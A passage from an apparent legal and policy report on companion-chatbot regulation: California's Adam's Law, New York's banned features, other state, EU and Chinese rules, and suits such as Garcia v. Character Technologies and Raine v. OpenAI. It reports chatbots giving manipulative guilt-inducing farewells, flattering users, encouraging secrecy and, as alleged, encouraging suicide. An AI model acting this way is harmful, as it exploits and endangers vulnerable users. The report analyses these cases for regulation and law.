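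The spring version of the ban, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), also covered any "feature, or technique" likely to interfere with a reasonable child's choices. That wording might have covered a manipulative farewell without a separate rule, but it would have left operators unsure which other messages were illegal.

### Who has to be audited

Operators need an independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later. They must repeat it every two years and before any substantial change that their own assessment links to a higher risk for children. The auditor must check whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and describe how the operator tested its safeguards. The rules on auditors' independence come largely from AB 1405, a statute that became law the day before Adam's Law, according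 to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and needs a reason to request the full report, which remains confidential. Operators post a shorter summary on their websites for the public. The July version would have required annual audits and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, but legislators dropped both requirements.

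The biggest weakness is that companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. OpenAI, Google and Meta earn too much to qualify, but most specialist companion apps earn far less than the threshold, as Character.AI's sale price suggests. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates of manipulative farewells in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, would probably be exempt too.

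Trade groups had warned about the burden on smaller companies, and an audit could cost a start-up a large share of its budget. But revenue is a poor measure of the risk to children. A threshold based on the number of child users would have exempted very small apps but not one as popular with minors as Character.AI.

### Penalties and private lawsuits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. That would seriously threaten a small operator, provided it had the money to pay. Among public prosecutors, only the attorney general can ask a court to order changes to the product.

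Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but only over some of the duties.

| Duty under Adam's Law | Could an outsider check compliance? | Can a harmed child sue over a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | No, the operator keeps it | No |
| Memory and notifications off by default | Yes, with a test account | Yes |
| Crisis protocol and limits on what the chatbot says | Partly, through test conversations | Yes |
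| No dark patterns in safety controls | Yes, with screenshots | No |
| A way for the public to report incidents | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Only from a summary | No |

A claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Unlike SB 243, the law does not set a minimum payment. It moves the duty to give children AI notices to a chapter that lets them recover only their actual losses. Legislators also removed the punitive damages that earlier versions of the bill allowed. These limits should discourage lawsuits over trivial glitches, but they also mean that few families will sue over an ordinary violation.

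The rules on incidents could help in the most serious cases. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of conversations with its chatbot, it must preserve the relevant records for at least three years. The preserved chats may be more useful to an investigator than anything in a risk assessment. The operator must also notify a parent if practicable, and the attorney general must set up a separate channel for complaints by 2028.

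### Do assessments change products?

Snap's experience suggests that an operator's own risk assessment does little by itself. Four versions recorded a high risk to teenagers, and none delayed the release of My AI or its extension to all users. The thorough fifth version came only after the ICO threatened to suspend the chatbot, and even then the changes were small. Snap may have assessed the risks properly in meetings, as its executive said, but the documents do not show it.

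Assessments can still help an enforcer later. If an operator writes that teenagers may become dependent on its chatbot and releases it without safeguards, a prosecutor has good evidence that the violation was intentional, a finding that triples the maximum penalty. Internal records played a similar role in the FTC's cases against Epic and Amazon. But operators' lawyers know this too, and may prefer that an assessment contain as little as possible.

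Protective defaults suit companion chatbots better than risk assessments do. They are specific, an inspector can check them in a few minutes, and they remove features that operators use to bring children back. They protect children less during a conversation, because a manipulative farewell can work without memory or notifications, even on a new user.

Assessments would be more useful if the law specified some of the tests. California could require operators to audit how their chatbots respond when simulated teenagers say goodbye, using a test like the one by De Freitas and colleagues, and to publish the share of manipulative replies. Operators would then have a good reason to lower that share before release.

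## Bans on specific chatbot behaviours

A risk assessment lets the operator decide which of its chatbot's behaviours might harm a child. New York and California have now listed such behaviours themselves, including what a chatbot says and what it pretends to be. New York's list takes effect on January 1, 2027, and California's on July 1.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28, 2026. The state Assembly had passed it unanimously, as Gioino (2026) reports in *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action*. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, prohibits operators from giving minors a chatbot with design features that:

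- suggest the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, even as a fictional character
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- present replies as its personal opinions or as emotional appeals
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy
- ask about or discuss the user's emotions unprompted
- use health or personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
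- deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or not seeking help
- put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

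An operator can offer these features only after checking a user's age by a permitted method, and only if it doesn't know that the user is a minor. An adult who refuses the check must therefore get the children's version. If a proper check mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, she may get the adult version, and the operator has probably not broken the law unless it learns her real age. The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that the statute refers to "actual knowledge" but in effect requires operators to check ages.

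The memory rule is narrower than Hochul suggested. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. The rule restricts only how a chatbot uses that information, so the operator can still store it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. No amendment to it appears to have passed, though New York sometimes amends a statute soon after the governor signs it.

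### What survived from the original bill

When Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in January, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) would have barred chatbots from describing themselves with "I", "my" or "me". The Business Council of New York State opposed the bill in a memo, *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), pointing out that a shopping assistant could no longer say "I found three options for you". Legislators later dropped the pronoun ban.

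Legislators also removed the bill's provision letting injured people sue, including for punitive damages. Under that bill, if a chatbot encouraged a user to hurt herself and she did, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. Families can still sue under general injury law, but the new statute does not give them that presumption. The final law also dropped liability for companies that only develop a model that another company turns into a companion.

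The rule on fiction became slightly looser. The original version would have stopped a chatbot from presenting itself as any real or fictional character. The final version applies only to characters that are human, are alive or feel human emotions. A chatbot still couldn't present itself as a dragon, but it might be allowed to present itself as a robot without feelings.

The rule at first covered only flattery that a chatbot put ahead of the user's safety, but it now covers any flattery. A homework helper that says "Brilliant question!" might break the law even though nobody is at risk.

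Most of the rest remained, including the limits on relationships, emotional appeals, unprompted emotional questions and memory. The maximum penalty and the attorney general's power to add to the list stayed the same.

### California's fourteen behaviours

Adam's Law covers much of the same ground. The text on GovBuddy lists fourteen behaviours, some of which the table combines.

| What operators must try to prevent in California | Closest rule in New York |
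|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating, or serious harm to others | Similar, but without harm to others |
| Diagnosing or treating the child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device | No claim to a professional relationship |
| Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with the child; depicting the child or anyone else in it | No sexually explicit conduct |
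| Discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern; helping her hide her use or get round parental controls | No encouragement of secrecy, isolation or avoiding help |
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often | No direct equivalent, but emotional appeals are off limits |
| Claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | Similar |
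| Asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship; showing advertising that breaks the law's other rules | None |
| Expressing romantic interest; claiming to understand the child through a special relationship; encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support | No personal relationship of any kind |
| Praising the child excessively for the context | No flattery at all |

New York's list is generally stricter than California's. In California, a chatbot can be a child's friend as long as it avoids romance and doesn't claim special understanding or encourage emotional reliance. It can also express an opinion or ask how the child is feeling.

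California's list is more precise than New York's about chatbots that try to keep users from leaving. An inspector can test whether a chatbot is "discouraging the child from taking breaks", whereas New York's attorney general would have to argue that a particular farewell was an emotional appeal or implied a relationship.

### Reasonable measures and unpredictable replies

Adam's Law requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviours, while New York prohibits them from providing the features at all. The difference matters because a language model can give different answers to the same message, and no known safeguard catches every bad reply.

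Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 10,000 replies, and a child receives 100 replies a day, or 36,500 a year. If each failure is independent, the chance that she sees at least one banned reply in a year is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^36,500 ≈ 97%

An operator with 10,000 such users would send about 36,500 banned replies a year. If New York counted each one as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $913 million. In California, the same operator might owe nothing if it could show that it had tested its chatbot properly and fixed the problems it found.

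New York might not count violations that way. The law prohibits unsafe "design features", so an operator could argue that one stray message isn't a design feature. The attorney general could reply that the definition covers features that generate such outputs "at any point" in an interaction. A court would probably be more sympathetic to an operator whose chatbot failed once in 10,000 replies than to one whose chatbot pleaded with every child who said goodbye.

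California's standard is fairer to a careful operator but harder to enforce. A prosecutor who finds a banned reply must show that a reasonable operator would have done more to prevent it, which usually requires internal test results. If the whole industry tests badly, bad testing could also look normal.

Colorado is trying to define the standard in advance. In August 2026, its attorney general proposed rules that list what the office would consider, including how well a company's safeguards work and whether the company tests, monitors and documents them. Tobey and colleagues expect the final rules to influence other states, because no other state with a companion chatbot law has comparable guidance.

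### Other state laws

Connecticut applies a stricter test, prohibiting companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Read literally, this could rule out almost any chatbot built on a large language model, however rarely such interactions occur. California's legislature passed AB 1064, a bill with a similar test, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that it might unintentionally keep minors from using these products at all. Adam's Law, which he signed the next year, relies on reasonable measures instead.

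Washington and Oregon deal with farewells more directly. Their laws cover messages to minors that simulate abandonment, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the date both laws take effect. The reminder intervals in the table come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). All four states also require a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

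| State | Main rule on behaviour towards minors | Reminders that the chatbot is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | No companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Hourly for minors, every three hours for adults |
| Colorado | Reasonable measures against replies that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support | Every three hours for everyone |
| Washington | Limits on manipulative engagement techniques, including romance and simulated abandonment | Hourly for minors, every three hours for adults |
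| Oregon | Limits on manipulative tactics, including simulated abandonment | Every three hours for minors |

Washington also lets injured people sue. According to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, a court can increase their damages up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 cap.

Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, lists a 2026 Tennessee statute that makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. Because the statute targets training, it avoids the problem of stray replies, but a prosecutor would need evidence of how and why the company trained the model as it did.

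### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, for adults as well as children. Its ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2, 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An authority has to prove several things to use the main provision:

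- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second provision covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it still requires material distortion of behaviour and either significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

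The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most individual messages. A court might accept that a chatbot distorted someone's behaviour by persuading her to keep chatting, but it would probably not treat a lost minute as significant harm. A pattern of such messages that disrupted a teenager's sleep for months would be a much stronger case.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers manipulation that a model picks up in training. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's non-binding guidelines treat techniques as manipulative if they are designed to influence people or objectively aimed at doing so. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. An operator that tested its chatbot's farewell messages and kept the most effective one would struggle to call the effect incidental.

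The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5 that apply from December 2. They cover sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, so they do not make it easier to act against emotional pressure. No authority appears to have fined a companion chatbot company under the manipulation ban.

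### China's rules on emotional dependence

China has gone further. In April 2026, five government agencies issued rules on humanlike AI services, effective July 15. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction. They probably do not apply to companies based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

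Article 8 forbids providers from catering excessively to users in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. Providers also may not manipulate users emotionally into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Article 10 forbids them from designing a service to replace real social contact or induce addiction. These rules protect adults as well as minors, but minors also may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services.

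Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to leave, such as an on-screen control, a voice command or a typed keyword. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, and the provider may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. These requirements are much easier to test than a ban on inducing dependence.

The fines are small, at most about $30,000 even when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. But in serious cases the authorities can order a provider to stop offering the service, and companies seem to have taken the threat seriously. Just Security reports that Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down user-made characters around the July deadline, with about ten days' notice. A third large assistant, Yuanbao, had already done so in June.

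Some users lost companions they had talked to every day for two years, and others lost characters modelled on dead relatives. ByteDance, which runs Doubao, directed users to its companion app, Maoxiang, and smaller apps kept running. Users may therefore have moved to other companion apps, some with weaker safeguards than the ones they left.

### "I have to go"

Suppose a 15-year-old is chatting with a character on a companion app. She types "I have to go", and the character replies, "Already? I'll be lonely without you."

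This reply probably contains several features that New York prohibits from January. "I'll be lonely" suggests that the character feels human emotions, "without you" implies a personal relationship, and the reply as a whole is an emotional appeal. The attorney general would not have to show that the girl stayed or suffered any harm. The operator's best defences are that she passed a proper age check or that one message is not a design feature.

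California's new rules would not apply until July. After that, the character's reply would count as claiming to feel emotion and arguably as discouraging a break, but it would not prove a violation on its own. A prosecutor would need to show that the operator had failed to take reasonable measures, for example by never testing how its characters respond to goodbyes. The girl could sue only over actual harm, such as serious emotional distress.

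Washington's and Oregon's laws probably cover the reply as simulated abandonment. Colorado could argue that the reply simulates emotional dependence, but the operator could again defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures. In Connecticut, the reply would be evidence of what the chatbot can do, and the state could argue that the company should not have offered the chatbot to minors at all.

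In the EU, the girl's age might count as a vulnerability, but a single reply would almost certainly not meet the test of significant harm. An authority would have to show that replies like this one kept her talking often enough to damage her health or education.

In China, the app would already be breaking the rules if the character played her boyfriend. If minors were allowed to talk to the character, the exit rule would apply, and "I'll be lonely" looks like an attempt to obstruct her exit by continuing the conversation. Because the rule exists to let people leave easily, the provider could argue only weakly that "I have to go" is ordinary conversation rather than a request to close the service. Still, a clearer rule would say that an ordinary goodbye counts as such a request.

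### The same reply to an adult

If the user is 40, New York's new law prohibits the reply only if the operator hasn't checked his age. New York's 2025 companion law covers adults, but the disclosures and suicide-prevention protocol it requires don't restrict a guilt-inducing goodbye.

Adam's Law does not protect him, and Washington's and Oregon's limits on simulated abandonment apply only to minors. Washington prohibits chatbots from expressly claiming to users of any age that they are human, but a chatbot can say it is lonely without making that claim.

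Europe's main ban on manipulation applies to lonely users, but its test of harm is demanding. The provision on vulnerable people is less likely to help them, since loneliness alone may not count as a "specific social or economic situation". Laws against deception and unfairness might help, but only if a regulator could show a misleading claim or a substantial injury.

China's exit rule applies to both him and the girl. It is the only rule here that would probably prohibit this single reply to an adult whose age the operator has confirmed.

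### Vague terms

Critics of New York's law object that operators cannot tell what it prohibits. Levy reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council asked whether an AI tutor could still say "I think you did a great job on that answer". The final text does not clearly allow this, because the sentence could count as both a personal opinion and flattery.

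The attorney general can write regulations to clarify such terms, and the office helped draft the bill, according to *Advanced AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported the bill. Regulations could exempt factual feedback on schoolwork, for example. But the law takes effect only about two months after Hochul signed it, so operators may have to design their products before they know the details.

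### Tutoring and fiction

The Business Council also warned that schools and libraries could lose useful tools, and that poorer students who use AI instead of a private tutor would suffer most. Legislators later added the exemption for research and efficiency tools. The law does not mention tutoring, and although the exemption might cover a program that can discuss only algebra, it would not cover ChatGPT.

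A general-purpose tutor might count as an authority figure because it acts as a teacher, and its memory of a student's difficulty with fractions last week might count as "matters personal to the user". California handles these problems better because it allows chatbots to remember educational settings and to offer proportionate praise.

Supporters of the New York bill had a good reason to include general-purpose chatbots. Common Sense Media argued that more young people use these than companion chatbots, and that a child who starts with homework may move on to personal problems and treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. Exempting any chatbot that can help with homework would therefore leave out some of the products that most worried the bill's supporters.

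New York's approach leaves less room for fiction. A 17-year-old studying *Hamlet* could ask a chatbot to explain Ophelia's grief, but the chatbot could not play Ophelia, even with a clear label. Common Sense Media's fact sheet does not discuss fiction. A better rule would let a chatbot express a character's feelings within a story, but not use those feelings to keep a child from leaving the conversation or to discourage her from talking to her parents.

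### Whether the rules exclude minors

The Business Council claimed that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. This overstates the effect on general assistants, which could offer children a more impersonal version. It is close to the truth for companion apps, because a personal relationship is central to what they offer. Many operators will probably exclude minors, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat. The alternative is a restricted version like the minors' mode of the Chinese app Maoxiang, which keeps only four characters, all of which help with schoolwork.

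Hochul sees this as largely the purpose of the law. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) quotes her as saying that no company should offer children chatbots that are "pretending to be their friend or more".

Some young people may lose support they value. Yanes cites a study by the research organisation RAND in which 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds had used chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Just Security describes a study with a similar rate of use in which 91.7% of users found the advice helpful. These helpfulness ratings don't show that the advice was good, or that it came from a companion chatbot. New York's law still allows a chatbot to respond when a child brings up her feelings, but makes it riskier for the chatbot to ask a withdrawn child whether she is all right.

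### Why adults get so little protection

American legislators wrote these laws largely in response to the deaths of teenagers such as Adam Raine. Legislators vote almost unanimously to protect children, but restrictions on what adults can talk about draw objections about free speech and personal choice. Emotional dependence is also hard to define. A widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may be avoiding other people, or he may have nobody else to talk to.

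But much of the best evidence of manipulation comes from adults. De Freitas and colleagues tested chatbot farewells on adults, and Chen and Hiniker studied the relationships of young adults. Adults are also susceptible to curiosity and guilt. These studies do not support the idea that only children need protection, though the age limit may be politically convenient.

Applying New York's whole list to adults would be a mistake, because it would take away companions that many people have knowingly chosen. The shutdowns in China show how painful losing a companion can be. A rule like China's Article 19 would interfere much less. An adult could keep a romantic companion that said it had enjoyed the evening, but it could not argue with him once he had said goodbye.

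Virginia may consider broader protection in 2027. SB 796, a bill listed by Public Citizen, would curb emotional dependence for users of all ages. The state Senate passed it in 2026, and legislators then carried it over to the next year.

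## Lawsuits by families under product liability law

The new chatbot statutes mostly govern what operators do from now on. Families whose children have died or been injured have sued under product liability law, which is much older and makes companies pay for the harm their dangerous products do. It protects adults as well as children, and it doesn't depend on whether a legislature has defined the term "companion chatbot".

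### What a family has to prove

In a strict liability claim for defective design, the family has to prove that the design was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Courts use two main tests for a defect. In some states, they ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In others, they weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and usually want evidence that the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. California accepts either test. Under the second, once a family there shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

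In a failure-to-warn claim, the family must show that the company knew or should have known about a danger, did not warn people adequately, and could have prevented the injury with an adequate warning.

To prove negligence, a family must show that the company had a duty to take care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused an injury. Negligence is harder to prove than strict liability in one respect, because the family must show that the company acted unreasonably. But it covers services as well as products, so a family can win without showing that an app is a product.

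Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with a 15-year-old every time she tries to log off, and after months of lost sleep she becomes seriously ill. Her lawyers could point to Flourish, which operates without manipulative farewells, as evidence that a safer design was feasible. A failure-to-warn claim would be harder to make, because the app would show the warning to the girl, while her parents would be more likely to act on it. The best evidence of negligence would be an internal test showing that the operator knew how long its farewells kept children talking.

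### Infinite scroll as a defect

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a parent generally can't sue TikTok over a harmful video that another user posted. Lawyers for young people instead sued social media companies over the design of their apps.

The families relied on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. The parents of two young people killed in a crash said the filter had encouraged driving at over 100 miles an hour. A federal appeals court let them sue because Snap had built the filter and could have made it safer without changing anything its users posted. Two years earlier, the same court had rejected a mother's suit against a website that recommended a message board to her son, who used it to buy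 heroin, because it treated the recommendations as publishing.

Hundreds of young people later sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, claiming that endless feeds, late-night notifications and weak age checks were defects. According to their complaint, users had to find about seven buttons on seven different screens to delete a Facebook or Instagram account. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the companies' request to dismiss the cases, in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation*. She rejected both sides' "all or nothing" arguments and considered each feature separately.

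| Feature | Could the design claim go ahead? |
|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Yes |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | Yes |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | Yes |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | Yes |
| Endless feeds | No, because of Section 230 |
| Recommendations chosen to maximise engagement | No, because of Section 230 |
| Notifications about other users' posts | No, because of Section 230 |
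| Notifications about the platform's own content | No, because of the First Amendment |

The federal plaintiffs therefore could not challenge several features as defects, including infinite scroll, the best-known example of addictive design. A month earlier, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees similar cases in Los Angeles, had ruled differently. She dismissed the strict liability claims because she did not consider the platforms to be products, but she let the young people sue for negligence over how features such as endless feeds worked.

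Section 230 should be less of an obstacle in companion chatbot cases, because the operator's own system writes the replies. An operator could still argue that a user supplied the character. That argument is fairly weak if, as one mother alleged about Character.AI, user-made characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. The free speech defense in the last row of the table may be a bigger problem for families. Section 230 doesn't protect an "I miss you" notification, because it is the operator's own content, but the operator can claim a right to free speech.

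### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of the social media cases to reach a jury was tried in Judge Kuhl's court. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., blamed the platforms for an addiction that began in her childhood and made her mental health problems worse. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On March 25, 2026, after five weeks, the jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

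In June, Judge Kuhl refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled yet. During the trial, the companies repeatedly questioned whether the evidence extended to content that Section 230 protects, so the appeals may depend on whether a jury can judge autoplay separately from the videos it plays.

Meta took in about $6 million every 20 minutes in 2024, so one verdict of that size is unlikely to change how it designs its apps. The thousands of similar cases are a larger threat. If 2,000 plaintiffs won the same amount, the companies would owe $12 billion.

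The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but the state brought that case under its consumer protection statute.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized her factual allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025).

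Sewell talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual, and one character asked him to stay faithful to her. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without her. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He also withdrew from his family and left the school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character that he could "come home" to her right away. She urged him to, and he died shortly afterwards.

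Character.AI asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that its app was a service and its characters' words were protected speech. In May 2025 she let most of the claims continue. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas and expressions in it. The design choices she cited included not confirming users' ages, offering no way to report problems, not letting users exclude indecent content, and giving characters human mannerisms such as stuttering.

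Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because the company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why the comparison held.

Florida law doesn't usually require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital does with a confined patient. Conway found another basis for a duty of care. She wrote that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. She also let the failure-to-warn claim continue, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

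The part of the ruling about Google may matter most in cases involving small companion apps. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing power that Character.AI needed, and Conway allowed her to sue Google as a component maker. If other courts agree, a family could recover money from a large AI company even when the app's operator has none.

### Criticism of the ruling

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the line between an app's defects and its ideas "illusory". In his view, design is part of what a developer expresses, and nobody can discuss a defect without discussing what the app does. He also thinks it is plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech.

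Goldman is right that some features are hard to classify. A character's stutter, for example, is both a design choice and dialogue. An age check or a report button is much easier to separate from the conversation, since Character.AI could add either without changing what its characters write. Goldman argued that courts could not constitutionally require age checks, but the Supreme Court weakened that objection a month after Conway's ruling, when it upheld age checks for pornography sites.

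JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes a broader objection from John McGinnis of Northwestern University. He argues that strict liability compensates people for visible harm but could discourage AI systems whose benefits are larger and less obvious. A court that weighs risks against benefits can partly account for those benefits, but it will hear from a bereaved parent and probably not from the users the same chatbot helped.

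### The January 2026 settlement

No higher court reviewed Conway's decision. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from FIRE, a free-speech group that criticised the ruling.

On January 7, 2026, court filings showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. About a week later Character.AI and the families' lawyers issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on young people's safety.

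Garcia had also asked for a court order requiring changes to how the chatbots worked, but the case settled before a judge decided whether she was entitled to one.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and helped him plan his death. They say OpenAI shortened its safety testing to release the model before a competitor, and later relaxed its instructions on conversations about self-harm. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

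OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It made several arguments:

- Adam had misused ChatGPT, because its terms prohibited using it for self-harm, getting round its safeguards, or using it under the age of 18 without a parent's consent.
- ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.
- He had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.
- Section 230 barred the claims.

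OpenAI's argument about misuse is weak if it could foresee the misuse, and it evidently did, since it had a policy on suicidal users. The terms of use may not help much either, since minors can usually withdraw from contracts. The referrals to help are better evidence for the company, although the Raines can reply that repeating a helpline number is not an adequate safeguard when the rest of the conversation continues. OpenAI also can't argue that the model caused the harm autonomously, because a California statute in force since January 2026 bars AI companies from using that defense.

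The case does not appear to have gone to trial.

### Later suits

By October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, had worked with other lawyers to file about a dozen cases against OpenAI in California's state courts, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The courts have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding so that a single judge can handle the questions they share. The group filed four more on October 14 and expects them to join the others. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

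Other plaintiffs describe different harms. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

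None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict. These cases and *Raine* could show how juries treat a general assistant that some people use as a companion.

### Causation in a suicide case

Even if a chatbot was badly designed, the family has to show that the design caused the death. Courts commonly ask whether the death would have happened without the defect, or whether the defect was a substantial factor in it. They also ask whether the company could have foreseen this kind of harm.

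Judges traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. Many now make exceptions, for example when the suicide was foreseeable or the defendant caused the mental state that led to it. These exceptions help families, particularly if the user had told the chatbot that he intended to kill himself.

Prior illness doesn't automatically defeat a claim. A company generally can't avoid liability by showing that a healthier person would not have been harmed, but it should pay only for the harm it added. In the K.G.M. trial, Meta pointed to the plaintiff's turbulent home life and earlier difficulties, but the jury still found that the platforms were a substantial factor in harming her.

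Assigning responsibility is harder when a person has died, because he can't describe what influenced him. Sewell's therapist blamed social media, and a jury could have heard evidence about his social media use, moods, school and family as well as Character.AI. A lonely teenager may use a chatbot heavily because he is already becoming ill, and the chatbot may then make his illness worse.

A jury may also reduce the award to reflect the user's own choices. If jurors in California put a family's loss at $5 million and found the user 20% responsible, the family would receive at most $4 million. Jurors will probably assign less responsibility to a 14-year-old than to an adult. The issue is different in the epilepsy case, because the woman's parents say she followed advice about her medication, and nobody suggests she meant to die.

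### What the chat logs add

In the social media cases, lawyers can show how long a girl used Instagram and which notifications she received, but they usually have to infer what she was thinking. A chat log records what a user said about his state of mind, what the chatbot replied and when. It can show whether he or the chatbot mentioned suicide first, and whether the conversation made him more or less willing to talk to his parents.

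Logs can also show what the company knew. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but the conversations continued. If so, OpenAI will have more trouble than a social media company would in arguing that it didn't know a particular teenager was in danger.

Experts could also enter the same messages into a version of the chatbot with stronger safeguards. The test would help show whether a safer design was feasible. It could not show that the user would have lived, because he would have answered the safer replies differently.

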